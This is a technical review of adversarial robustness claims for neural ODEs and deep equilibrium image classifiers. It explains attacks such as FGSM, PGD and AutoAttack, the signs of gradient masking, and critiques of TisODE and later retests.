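# Adversarial robustness claims for neural ODEs and deep equilibrium models

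## Neural ODEs, deep equilibrium models and how their robustness is tested

A conventional neural network passes its input through a fixed stack of layers. Neural ordinary differential equations (neural ODEs) and deep equilibrium models (DEQs) replace part of that stack with an equation and use its solution as the output. The equation is a differential equation in a neural ODE and a fixed-point equation in a DEQ. A numerical routine called the solver computes the solution.

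Neural ODEs and DEQs can classify images, and like other image classifiers they are vulnerable to adversarial examples. These are images that an attacker has altered slightly, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network assigns them the wrong label. Since 2019 many papers have argued that neural ODEs and DEQs resist these alterations better than conventional networks do. The argument draws on the theory of dynamical systems, which gives conditions under which a small disturbance dies out. Researchers hope that if a network is designed to meet those conditions, the attacker's alteration will die out too.

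### From the residual block to the neural ODE

The residual block, the unit from which the widely used ResNet classifiers are built, computes a correction and adds it to its input:

$$z_{k+1} = z_k + f_k(z_k)$$

Here $z_k$ is the list of numbers (the features) that represents the image at depth $k$, and $f_k$ is a small group of trainable layers. This has the same form as the simplest recipe for solving a differential equation on a computer. For the equation $dz/dt = f(z,t)$, Euler's method moves the solution forward by a step of length $h$ with

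$$z(t+h) = z(t) + h\, f(z(t),t)$$

and $h=1$ gives the residual block, with depth in the role of time. Now let a single group of layers $f$, which receives $t$ as an extra input, serve at every depth, and shrink the step: two steps of 1/2, ten steps of 1/10, and so on. In the limit the features move along a continuous curve. Yan, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, write the result as

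$$\frac{dz}{dt} = f_\theta(z(t),t), \qquad z(0)=z_{\text{in}}, \qquad z_{\text{out}} = z(T) = z(0)+\int_0^T f_\theta(z(t),t)\,dt$$

where $\theta$ stands for the trainable weights and the end time $T$ is 1 in practice. They assume that $f_\theta$ is continuous in $t$ and Lipschitz in $z$, meaning that its values at two states differ by at most a constant times the distance between the states. Under that assumption exactly one trajectory leaves each starting state.

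In practice a solver approximates the integral. Some solvers, such as Euler's method and the more accurate RK4, take steps of fixed length. Adaptive solvers, such as Dopri5, adjust the step length to keep an estimated error below a tolerance. Yan and colleagues used Euler's method with a step of 0.1, so their continuous network ran as ten residual blocks with shared weights. This matters because the theorems concern the exact curve, but an attacker faces the program that approximates it. The gradients needed for training and attacks come either from backpropagation through the solver's steps or from the adjoint method, which solves a second differential equation backwards in time.

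A neural ODE outputs as many numbers as it receives, so it cannot on its own turn an image into ten class scores. The classifier therefore usually has three parts: convolutional layers that extract features, an ODE block that transforms them, and a linear classifier that computes the scores. To compare this design with a conventional network, Yan and colleagues replaced only the ODE block with a residual block and kept the number of parameters nearly equal (about 140,000 for handwritten digits).

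The attacker changes the image rather than $z(0)$, so the feature extractor can amplify a small change before it reaches the ODE block. No property of the ODE block limits this amplification, so no stability argument about the block alone can rule it out. Yan and colleagues relied on weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, to limit it.

### Deep equilibrium models

A DEQ also starts from a stack of layers that share their weights, but each layer receives the original input $x$ again:

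$$z_n = f_\theta(z_{n-1};x), \qquad n = 1,2,\dots$$

If the states converge as the stack grows, they converge to a fixed point, a state that the layer maps to itself: $z^* = f_\theta(z^*;x)$. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models* (Yang, Pang and Liu, 2023) explains that a DEQ replaces the stack with a solver that looks for $z^*$ directly. One such solver is Broyden's method, a root-finding routine that usually needs fewer iterations than applying the layer repeatedly. Memory use does not grow with the number of iterations, because the gradient (called the implicit gradient) comes from the fixed-point equation, not from a record of the solver's steps.

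A one-dimensional example shows why the layer needs $x$ at every iteration. Suppose $f(z;x)=0.5z+x$ and $x=1$. Starting from 0, the iteration gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, converging to 2, as it does from any other starting value. In general the fixed point is $2x$, which depends on the input added at each step but not on the starting value.

Yang and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees that a general DEQ has a fixed point or that the solver will reach it. Monotone DEQs, a subfamily, guarantee both by constraining the weights.

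### Why stable dynamics might help, and where the argument is thin

The robustness claims all rest on the intuition that stable dynamics should damp a small change in the input. In the neural ODE $dz/dt=-z$, for example, the gap between any two trajectories shrinks by a factor of $e^{-T}$, which is about 0.37 for $T=1$. But $dz/dt=+z$ is also a neural ODE, and over the same time it multiplies the gap by about 2.72. In general, the differential equation guarantees only that the gap grows by at most a factor of $e^{LT}$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant, and this bound can be very large. Damping has to come from something else, such as a penalty during training, a constraint on the weights, or added noise.

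Damping is not enough either, because a flow that pulls all states together also pulls different classes, such as cats and dogs, towards each other. If every distance halves, the linear classifier can double its weights, and the same attack works as well as before. A flow that shrinks distances within each class but keeps the classes apart would help, but that is much harder to arrange for images the network has never processed.

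For DEQs, Yang and colleagues describe the expectation in terms of a local attractor: nudge the state away from the fixed point and further iterations pull it back. In the example above each iteration does halve an error in $z$. An attacker, however, changes $x$, which enters afresh at every iteration. Moving $x$ from 1 to 1.1 moves the fixed point from 2 to 2.2, so the change comes out doubled. More generally, suppose the layer shrinks distances in $z$ by a factor $\rho<1$ and responds to a change in $x$ by at most $\kappa$ times its size. The fixed points $z^*$ for $x$ and $\tilde z^*$ for $x+\delta$ then satisfy

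$$\|\tilde z^*-z^*\| \le \rho\,\|\tilde z^*-z^*\| + \kappa\|\delta\|, \qquad\text{hence}\qquad \|\tilde z^*-z^*\| \le \frac{\kappa}{1-\rho}\,\|\delta\|$$

The bound is finite, which is useful, but it may be large. Yang and colleagues note that earlier experiments had already found an ordinary DEQ vulnerable to adversarial attacks, contrary to the attractor picture.

### The attacks

Most tests in this field give the attacker full knowledge of the network but limit the change to any single pixel value. This limit is the perturbation radius $\varepsilon$. On CIFAR-10, the standard benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual radius is 8/255, or 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still labels correctly after the attack, and clean accuracy is the share it labels correctly without one.

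An undefended network has essentially no robust accuracy at this radius. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) attacked a normally trained ResNet-18 with 94.36% clean accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 49.09% at 1/255, 4.86% at 2/255 and zero at 4/255.

The basic attacks use the gradient of the training loss with respect to the pixels, which shows in which direction to push each one. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step: it moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

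$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L(f(x^t),y)\big)$$

where $y$ is the correct label, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ puts any pixel that has strayed outside the radius back on its edge. PGD-20 means 20 such steps. PGD usually raises the cross-entropy loss, but the gradient of that loss nearly vanishes when a network is very confident. The CW loss, named after Carlini and Wagner, avoids this by using the gap between the highest score of a wrong class and the score of the right one.

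Query-only attacks use the network's outputs without access to its gradients. SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) adds a small random pattern to the image, separately subtracts the same pattern from the original, and estimates a gradient by comparing the two losses. The Square attack changes randomly placed square patches of the image and keeps a change if it brings the network closer to an error.

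AutoAttack combines four attacks whose settings the tester does not tune. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them: a version of PGD with automatic step sizes on the cross-entropy loss; the same method aimed at chosen wrong classes, with a loss based on the rescaled gap between class scores; FAB, which looks for the nearest decision boundary; and Square. An image counts as robust only if none of the four makes the model misclassify it.

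The choice of attack affects measured robustness more for some networks than for others. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues evaluated most of their networks with 40 PGD steps on the CW loss and estimated that the resulting accuracy was about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack would give. The gap is far wider in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), where one network scores 51.31% under PGD-50 and 42.43% under AutoAttack. Any attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, since a better attack might find more errors, so a robustness figure is hard to interpret without knowing which attack produced it.

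### Adversarial training

The defence with the best record is to train on adversarial examples. In the notation of Bartoldson and colleagues the aim is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

so that an attack searches for the worst perturbation of each training image and the weights then adapt to it. PGD-AT uses PGD for the inner search and trains on what it finds. TRADES trains on the clean image and adds a penalty, with an adjustable weight, for any difference between the network's predictions on the clean and the perturbed version.

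Adversarial training attacks every training image, and according to Bartoldson and colleagues, an iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. For a neural ODE or a DEQ, each attack step also requires another run of the solver, which helps explain why designers would like the dynamics to provide robustness without adversarial training.

A network trained only on one-step adversarial examples can learn to resist the one-step attack and no others. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports that, at a radius of 12/255, a network trained on FGSM examples reaches 80.23% clean accuracy but 0.00% under AutoAttack.

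### Gradient masking and its four signs

Gradient-based attacks depend on useful gradients. Gradient masking (or gradient obfuscation) occurs when a defence makes the gradients useless or misleading, so the attack fails even though adversarial examples exist. Measured robustness then exceeds true robustness. Neural ODEs and DEQs have their own source of masking because they use a solver to get from image to label, and the gradient that standard software returns may be for a slightly different computation from the one the solver carried out.

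Gradient masking and real robustness can occur together, which makes them harder to tell apart. MeanSparse, a method by Amini and colleagues, replaces every feature value close to its average with the average itself. Within that band the output is constant and the derivative is zero, which gives a gradient attack no information about those features. Amini and colleagues say that this masks the gradient. They then attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with Square, which needs no gradient, and found that MeanSparse still raised accuracy from 57.37% to 60.30%. They also built an adaptive attack, designed for this defence, that avoids perturbations the averaging would erase. It lowered accuracy only from 53.89% to 53.56%, compared with 51.56% for the same network without MeanSparse. Most of the gain looks real, but they ran the adaptive attack only on this small network, not on the large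 one that holds the CIFAR-10 record.

Four signs in a table of results point to masking. The later cases refer to them by number.

1. **A one-step attack beats an iterative one.** PGD can reach every image that FGSM can reach and has more chances to correct its course. If FGSM nevertheless causes more errors, the gradients after the first step are leading PGD astray, or the tester gave PGD steps too short to cross the allowed radius. The PGD figure is worthless either way.
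2. **A query-only attack beats a gradient attack.** SPSA and Square work with less information, so they should do worse. In the ResNet-18 of Amini and colleagues, before they added MeanSparse, the order is the healthy one: 57.37% survive Square, and 49.12% survive the PGD variants from AutoAttack.
3. **Accuracy barely falls as the radius grows.** At a radius of 128/255 an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, at which point no classifier can do better than guess. A curve that stays flat on the way there reflects a failing attack. The same adversarially trained ResNet-18 falls from 84.59% on clean images to 49.12% at 8/255, 28.12% at 12/255 and 11.97% at 16/255.
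4. **Accuracy keeps falling with many more steps.** A sound attack levels off. If 100 steps find many more errors than 20, and 1,000 more again, the search had not finished, and the figure for 20 steps measures the tester's patience.

Any one of these signs makes a table unreliable, but a table without them may still overstate robustness, because all its attacks could share the same bad gradient. For this reason, the evaluation checklist that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019, as *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* summarises it, calls for adaptive as well as varied attacks, and for a check that each attack has converged.

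Current practice covers some of these signs. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports results for FGSM, PGD-20, PGD-100, a 30-step CW attack and AutoAttack side by side, so a reader can quickly check signs 1 and 4. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a testing tool that automates a check similar to sign 2, using a threshold on the discrepancy between attacks that use the network's internals and attacks that do not.

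A good AutoAttack score is weaker evidence of robustness for a DEQ or a noise-injecting neural ODE than for a plain convolutional network. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, explain that RobustBench, the public leaderboard built on AutoAttack, excludes defences that use randomness or an optimization loop when they classify an image, because adaptive attacks often break them and a fair test takes more care. Some neural ODE defences inject noise during classification, and a DEQ runs an iterative solver, which is at least closely related to an optimization loop.

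### Where robust accuracy stands

As of July 2026, the highest CIFAR-10 score on RobustBench at radius 8/255 was 75.28%, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). A very large convolutional network with MeanSparse added achieved it in 2024. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, AAAI 2025) reported a transformer that came within a third of a point of that score. Every network in the table below gets its robustness from adversarial training, and all but one also trained on synthetic images from a generative model.

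| Network | Synthetic training images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.62% | 55.27% | Huang and colleagues |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 91.12% | 63.35% | Huang and colleagues |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% | Huang and colleagues |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% | Amini and colleagues |
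| ViT-L/2 (transformer) | yes | 95.76% | 74.97% | Wu and colleagues |
| WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | 300 million | 93.63% | 75.28% | Amini and colleagues |

Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained the WideResNet-94-16, fitted curves to many training runs and predict that accuracy on attacked images will plateau near 90%, however much computing power is used. They estimate that people also score around 90% on these images, because roughly one in ten no longer fits its original label after the attack.

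Making a network robust also lowers its accuracy on clean images. Bunzel matched 96 of the 98 CIFAR-10 networks on this leaderboard with an undefended network of the same or a related architecture. All 96 were less accurate than their counterparts on clean images, by an average of 7.59 percentage points.

The 55.27% in the top row, or the 49.12% that the adversarially trained ResNet-18 keeps, is a fairer comparison for the neural ODE and DEQ papers than the record, since most of them use far smaller networks and no synthetic data. An ordinary network trained only on clean images scores zero at 8/255. A reported score of 50% or more for a neural ODE or DEQ the size of a ResNet-18, trained the same way, would mean that its dynamics achieve what otherwise takes full adversarial training. That could be true, but masking is the likelier explanation until someone has run the attacks that would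 expose it.

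## TisODE and the argument from trajectories that never cross

Yan and colleagues described their ICLR 2020 paper as the first systematic study of how robust neural ODEs are. They argued that every neural ODE has some built-in robustness because its trajectories cannot cross. They added two constraints meant to strengthen this robustness and called the result the time-invariant steady neural ODE (TisODE). The theorem about crossing is correct, but robustness does not follow from it.

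### Non-crossing and the sandwich

Under the Lipschitz condition, only one trajectory of $dz/dt=f(z,t)$ passes through each state at each time. Two trajectories that start apart can therefore never meet.

Yan and colleagues drew their conclusion from a one-dimensional picture. Let $z_1$ start at the feature value of a correctly classified image, with one neighbour $z_2$ starting below it and another, $z_3$, above. A trajectory that starts between the neighbours can never get past either of them. A perturbed copy $\tilde z_1$ that starts closer to $z_1$ than both neighbours therefore satisfies

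$$|\tilde z_1(T)-z_1(T)| \le |z_3(T)-z_2(T)|$$

They held that a conventional network has no such bound, and concluded that neural ODEs are intrinsically robust.

The inequality is true, but nothing limits its right-hand side. For example, the solutions of $dz/dt=3z$ are $z(0)e^{3t}$, which never cross. Starting states of 1.00 and 1.01 become about 20.09 and 20.29 at $t=1$, so a gap of 0.01 grows to about 0.2. Any trajectory that starts between these two stays between them, but the two move apart. An ordinary layer that multiplies its input by 20 also keeps numbers in order, so its outputs are sandwiched in the same way, but this doesn't make it more robust.

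The sandwich argument fails in two or more dimensions, because two trajectories can't enclose a third. Suppose $dx/dt=-3x$ and $dy/dt=3y$, with the clean features at $(0,0)$ and neighbours at $(0.01,0)$ and $(-0.01,0)$. By $t=1$ the neighbours are only 0.001 apart. A perturbed copy that starts at $(0,0.005)$, closer to the clean features than either neighbour, ends at $(0,0.1)$. Its final distance from the clean features is 100 times the gap between the neighbours, and it gets there by moving in the $y$ direction, without crossing either neighbour's trajectory. Enclosing a point in the plane takes a ring of neighbours, and this flow stretches a ring of radius 0.01 until it reaches 0.2 in the $y$ direction. The ODE block in the MNIST network acts on 64 feature maps, so its state has thousands of dimensions.

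Non-crossing does not distinguish neural ODEs from residual networks either. The blog post *neural ode robustness* (2020), a small replication of the study, points out that Euler's method also keeps distinct states distinct if the step is short enough relative to the Lipschitz constant. A residual block is an Euler step of length 1, which is short enough if that constant is below 1.

The explanation still spread to other papers. *Robust Prototypical Few-Shot Organ Segmentation with Regularized Neural-ODEs* (2022), a paper on medical images, repeats it as a reason to expect robustness, alongside the rival theory that the solver misleads the attack.

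### Grönwall's inequality

The bound that does hold in any number of dimensions is the factor $e^{LT}$ from the previous section, which comes from Grönwall's inequality. Write $g(t)$ for the distance between two trajectories and $L$ for the Lipschitz constant of $f$. The distance can change no faster than the difference between the two velocities, which is at most $L\,g(t)$. Integrating this from the starting distance gives

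$$g(0)\,e^{-Lt} \;\le\; g(t) \;\le\; g(0)\,e^{Lt}$$

The lower bound on the left quantifies the non-crossing theorem by showing that the gap between trajectories may shrink, but never to zero in finite time. Robustness depends on the upper bound on the right, which limits how much the gap can grow. The example $dz/dt=3z$ has $L=3$ and reaches that limit exactly, so the Lipschitz constant alone cannot give a better bound.

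Yan and colleagues state the upper bound themselves and acknowledge that the distance between neighbouring curves is what matters. They judged the Lipschitz constant too hard to bound directly, so they designed TisODE to avoid doing so.

### The time shift and the steady-state loss

TisODE first removes $t$ from the inputs of $f$, so that the velocity depends only on the state. A trajectory that starts from a point which another trajectory reaches at time $T'$ then follows the same path, $T'$ ahead of it. If the perturbed features happen to equal $z_1(T')$, the perturbed output is $z_1(T+T')$. For $T'$ between 0 and $T$ this gives

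$$\|\tilde z_1(T)-z_1(T)\| = \|z_1(T+T')-z_1(T)\| \le \left\|\int_T^{2T}|f(z_1(t))|\,dt\right\|$$

where $|f|$ takes the absolute value of each component. The right-hand side involves only the clean trajectory, which makes it easy to compute during training: the solver carries on to $2T$ instead of stopping at $T$. Yan and colleagues sum it over the training images, call the sum the steady-state loss, and add it to the ordinary training loss with a weight of 0.1. A small value means that the state has almost stopped moving by the time the classifier reads it.

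The condition "happen to equal" limits the derivation to perturbed points that lie on the clean image's own trajectory, ahead of its starting point. These points form a one-dimensional curve in a space with thousands of dimensions. An attacker looking for the most damaging direction has no reason to choose one along this curve, and the inequality gives no bound for any other direction.

A state can also be stationary without being stable. In $dz/dt=3z$, an image whose features are exactly at $z=0$ stays there, so it contributes nothing to the steady-state loss, but a perturbation of 0.01 grows to 0.2 after one unit of time. The loss measures the speed along the clean trajectory, while damping depends on how the speed changes between neighboring trajectories.

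### The identity map meets every constraint

Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021) raised a simpler objection in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*. If all the weights of $f$ are zero, so that $f=0$, every trajectory stays at its starting point and none of them cross. The dynamics do not depend on time, and the steady-state loss is zero. But the ODE block is then the identity map, which passes every perturbation to the classifier without shrinking it, and the model is equivalent to an ordinary convolutional network with a few layers removed.

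Kang and colleagues write that no state can be a Lyapunov-stable equilibrium when $f=0$, because they reserve that term for equilibria that attract nearby states. Under the usual definition, however, every state qualifies, since trajectories that start close stay close. Li, Zou and Liu (2022), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks via Neural Dynamic System*, use the same equation as an example of equilibria that are stable but not asymptotically stable, so a perturbation neither grows nor dies out. The objection to TisODE still holds, because the dynamics must contract to remove a perturbation, and neither of TisODE's constraints requires contraction. Kang and colleagues built their own defence, SODEF, around equilibria that do attract nearby states.

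Nobody has shown that training drives TisODE all the way to the identity. The classification loss may well keep $f$ active before time $T$. But the constraints allow a solution that gives no protection, so any robustness has to be shown by experiment.

### The original experiments

Yan and colleagues tested on MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and ImgNet10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. For ImgNet10, they used 3,000 training and 300 test images per class, resized to 128 by 128 pixels. The networks were small, with four convolutional layers for the first two datasets and nine for ImgNet10. They trained each network three times and averaged the results. "CNN" below means the version with a residual block, and "ODENet" the version with a plain ODE block.

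The comparison with TisODE trained every network on both clean images and copies with random Gaussian noise. On MNIST, the noise had a standard deviation of 50, 75 or 100 on the 255-step brightness scale, whereas attack radii are on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Attack and radius | CNN | ODENet | TisODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM, 0.3 | 54.2% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| MNIST, PGD, 0.2 | 32.9% | 64.7% | 67.4% |
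| MNIST, PGD, 0.3 | 0.0% | 13.0% | 13.2% |
| SVHN, FGSM, 5/255 | 25.3% | 49.4% | 51.6% |
| SVHN, PGD, 5/255 | 14.0% | 27.2% | 28.2% |
| ImgNet10, FGSM, 5/255 | 40.9% | 42.0% | 44.3% |
| ImgNet10, PGD, 5/255 | 11.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |

Most of the gain on MNIST and SVHN comes from replacing the residual block with an ODE block. Time-invariance and the steady-state loss together add between 0.2 and 2.7 points under PGD. The 0.2-point gain, on MNIST at radius 0.3, is well within the spread between training runs. On ImgNet10, the hardest of the three datasets, the plain ODE block gains about one point.

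*Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms* (Yan, 2022), a doctoral thesis that restates the study, states that these percentages count only images the network classified correctly before the attack. They are therefore not quite robust accuracy as defined earlier. With clean accuracy around 80% on ImgNet10, TisODE's 14.5% is about 11.6% of all test images.

The table passes two of the four checks for masking. PGD does more damage than FGSM at equal radius (sign 1), and accuracy falls as the radius grows (sign 3). The other two checks can't be done because there is no query-only attack to compare with (sign 2), and neither the paper nor the thesis gives the number of PGD steps, which is needed to tell whether the attack had levelled off (sign 4).

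One result looks much better for TisODE. After adversarial training with FGSM at radius 0.3 on MNIST, accuracy under PGD at the same radius was 78.9% for TisODE, 12.3% for ODENet and 5.3% for the CNN. If the TisODE figure is sound, the steady-state loss stops a network from learning to resist only the one-step attack. But the same TisODE network scores 66.5% under FGSM at radius 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image uniform grey (sign 3) and a perfect attack would reduce the network to guessing. One gradient step therefore misses most of the adversarial examples that must exist for this network, and a PGD run of unknown length may miss many too. I would want to see results from a query-only attack before believing the 78.9%.

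Yan and colleagues also combined TisODE with a defence that randomly resizes and pads the image before classifying it. On MNIST at radius 0.3, accuracy under PGD was 66.0% for the combination and 55.5% for a CNN with the same randomisation. These figures are weak evidence of robustness because, in a later chapter of the thesis, Yan lists that defence among methods that obfuscate gradients and notes that adaptive attacks have shown such methods to be insecure.

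### The retest

Kang and colleagues retrained ODENet and TisODE without Gaussian noise or adversarial examples. They used a fifth-order Runge–Kutta solver and attacked the networks with 20 PGD steps of size 0.1. They first used small networks, then put the ODE block behind a much larger feature extractor, which also let them compare against a network without an ODE block.

| Network and attack | No ODE block | ODENet | TisODE |
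|---|---|---|---|
| Small, MNIST, PGD, 0.3 | not tested | 0.29% | 0.4% |
| Small, CIFAR-10, PGD, 0.1 | not tested | 7.8% | 7.4% |
| Large, MNIST, PGD, 0.3 | 0.31% | 1.56% | 1.82% |
| Large, CIFAR-10, PGD, 0.1 | 3.09% | 3.21% | 3.80% |
| Large, CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | 0.00% | 1.33% | 4.06% |

The AutoAttack row uses CIFAR-100, a version of the benchmark with a hundred classes, and limits the overall (Euclidean) size of the change to 0.5 instead of limiting the change to each pixel.

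On MNIST, TisODE's accuracy drops from 13.2% to 0.4% at the same radius. On CIFAR-10, the small TisODE does slightly worse than the plain ODE block. Kang and colleagues were comparing rivals with their own defence, which is a reason to read the baselines with care, but a 20-step attack is ordinary and a stronger one could only lower the figures.

The CIFAR-10 radius is harder to interpret. On the ordinary pixel scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.1 is about 25/255, three times the usual size. But Kang and colleagues divided the pixels by a standard deviation of about 0.2, and if the radius applies after that rescaling, it corresponds to only about 5/255. Each PGD step was also as long as the whole radius, which makes the attack crude because it cannot take smaller steps. The 7.4% is therefore best read as a loose upper limit at an uncertain radius.

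The retest does not isolate the cause of the drop on MNIST, since the training, the solver and probably the attack all changed at once, but training noise is the best candidate. The original study's only PGD result for an ODENet trained on clean images alone is 11.8% accuracy at radius 0.2, with Euler steps of 0.05. The noise-trained ODENet, with steps of 0.1, kept 64.7% at that radius. The training noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.39 per pixel, about as large as the attack, so its benefit is not surprising.

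### What could explain the original gains

Noise training cannot explain why ODENet beat the CNN, because both had it. The solver's step control cannot explain it either. *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* (2020) traces the apparent robustness of another neural ODE to solvers that adapt their step length, but Yan and colleagues used Euler's method with a fixed step. They also used ordinary backpropagation, which gives the correct gradient of the network's computation when the step is fixed. That gradient can still be uninformative, for instance where the loss is flat, so their setup rules out only one kind of gradient masking.

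Part of the gain is probably real. Among networks trained only on clean MNIST images, ODENet kept 73.2% accuracy under the heaviest random noise, while the CNN kept 56.4%. Random noise doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking can't explain that difference. Some property of ODENet makes it smoother on average, although resisting random perturbations is much easier than resisting the worst one.

ODENet's advantage most likely comes from the way the block reuses its layers. ODENet applied them ten times in small steps, while the CNN it was compared with applied them once. In an appendix, Yan and colleagues ran a fairer comparison between an ODENet with 20 Euler steps and a ResNet with 20 blocks that share their weights, both trained on clean MNIST images. Under FGSM at radius 0.3, the ResNet scored 49.7% and the ODENet 53.4%. In the original comparison, the CNN scored 24.0% and the ODENet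 42.1%, so the gap shrank from 18 points to less than four once both networks did the same amount of computation. Under PGD at radius 0.2, the ODENet still led the ResNet, with 11.8% against 4.8%.

The main remaining difference between those two networks is the step factor. The ODENet multiplies each correction by 0.05, and the ResNet adds it in full. If both had the same layers, with an illustrative Lipschitz constant of 3, 20 small steps could enlarge a gap between two inputs by a factor of at most $1.15^{20}$, or about 16, and 20 full steps by up to $4^{20}$, or about a trillion. Training could undo the difference by making the ODENet's corrections larger, but weight decay discourages that. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Robust ResNet*, had already proposed the step factor as a way to control the robustness of ordinary residual networks. On this reading, the benefit comes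 from small corrections, which any residual network can have, and not from trajectories that never cross.

Luck in training may also contribute. *neural ode robustness* compared 15 networks that took one full Euler step with 11 that took four steps of 1/4. Under FGSM at 0.15 they averaged 57.5% and 63.4% respectively, but with standard deviations of 27 and 23 points. More than half the networks did very badly and the rest did much better, and the paper found no reason for the split. PGD at 0.15 brought accuracy close to zero. After adversarial training with FGSM, the spread became small and a difference emerged, 95.1% against 95.7%. The three runs per network in the original study agreed with each other far more closely than these networks did, so luck is unlikely to be the full explanation.

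### The argument from step size

Chu, Wei and Zhao (2020), in *Towards Natural Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, reached a similar conclusion by way of the solver's error. Let $e_n$ be the gap between the clean and the perturbed state after $n$ Euler steps of length $h$. Each step enlarges it by a factor of at most $1+hL$, so

$$\|e_n\| \le (1+hL)^n\,\|e_0\| \le e^{nhL}\,\|e_0\|$$

This is Grönwall's inequality in discrete form, with $nh$ as the total time. Chu and colleagues argue that the bound holds only as $h$ approaches zero, that it fails for a ResNet because its steps have length 1, and that a weaker version holds for a neural ODE.

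But the derivation doesn't depend on $h$ being small, and both inequalities also hold at $h=1$. If the total time stays fixed, shorter steps loosen the bound. For $L=3$ and a total time of 1, the factor is 4 with one step, 13.8 with ten and 20.1 as the step size approaches zero. The small steps in the previous comparison helped because they cut the total time from 20 to 1. Chu and colleagues ran their own neural ODEs to an end time of 100 on MNIST and 500 on CIFAR-10. With $L=1$ and a time of 500, the bound allows a perturbation to grow by a factor of about $10^{217}$.

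Chu and colleagues also tested the idea on ResNets. They trained eleven copies of a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, with $h$ ranging from 1 down to $10^{-10}$, and attacked them with FGSM examples made on another network. None showed clear robustness, and the networks with the smallest $h$ hardly learned. Chu and colleagues took this as a practical limitation of ResNets. The result fits the identity-map objection at least as well, because shrinking $h$ with a fixed number of blocks turns the whole stack into the identity unless training enlarges the corrections to compensate.

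Their neural ODEs nevertheless scored remarkably well under attack. On CIFAR-10, the neural ODE kept 59.06% accuracy against PGD-20 at radius 8/255, compared with 41.61% to 44.72% for three adversarially trained ResNet-18s. It did so without training on any attacked images, and its clean accuracy was only 69.94%. FGSM accuracy barely changed as the radius grew, going from 60.70% at 8/255 to 60.67% at 20/255 on CIFAR-10 and from 97.50% at 0.2 to 97.48% at 0.5 on MNIST.

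The last figure cannot reflect real robustness, because a radius of 0.5 again lets an attacker turn every image uniform grey. The flat curve is a clear case of sign 3. PGD with 40 steps of 0.01 left accuracy at 75.23% at the same radius, which cannot reflect real robustness for the same reason.

Chu and colleagues also ran the Boundary Attack, which needs only the predicted label. It starts from a heavily altered, misclassified image and moves it back towards the original while keeping it misclassified. With just 1,000 queries per attack, it had almost no effect on MNIST, but they report that the neural ODE failed against it too on CIFAR-10. They used the Dopri5 solver, the adaptive method that *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* singles out for its masking effect.

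## How an attacker gets gradients through an ODE solver

Standard software gives PGD exact gradients for the feature extractor and the linear classifier. For the ODE block between them, the attacker must choose between the adjoint method and backpropagation through the solver. The two methods can return very different gradients on a strongly damped network.

### The adjoint method

Write $a(t)=\partial L/\partial z(t)$ for the sensitivity of the loss to the state at time $t$. For one short Euler step of length $h$, the chain rule gives

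$$a(t) \approx \big(I + h\,J^\top\big)\,a(t+h), \qquad J=\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of $f$ with respect to the state. As $h$ goes to zero this becomes the adjoint equation:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -J(z(t),t)^\top a(t), \qquad a(T)=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z(T)}$$

Backpropagating through the classifier gives $a(T)$. Solving the equation backwards from $T$ to 0 then gives $a(0)$, and backpropagating that through the feature extractor gives the gradient with respect to the pixels. Training also requires an integral to compute the gradient with respect to the weights, but an attacker can skip it.

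Because $J$ depends on the state, the backward solve needs $z(t)$ at every time point it uses. The adjoint method, which Chen and colleagues brought to neural ODEs in 2018, stores only $z(T)$ and reconstructs the other states by running the original equation backwards alongside the adjoint equation. Its memory use therefore does not grow with the number of steps in the forward solve.

### Backpropagation through the solver

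A solver run is also just a long chain of additions and multiplications, which software can differentiate like any other network. For Euler's method the rule is

$$a_k = \big(I + h\,J(z_k,t_k)^\top\big)\,a_{k+1}$$

where $z_k$ are the states the solver actually visited. The result is the exact derivative of the number the network computed, including the solver's errors, which is what an attacker wants. *Efficient, Accurate and Stable Gradients for Neural ODEs* (2024) describes this route as generally preferred for training too, because its gradient is exact and the adjoint's is an approximation.

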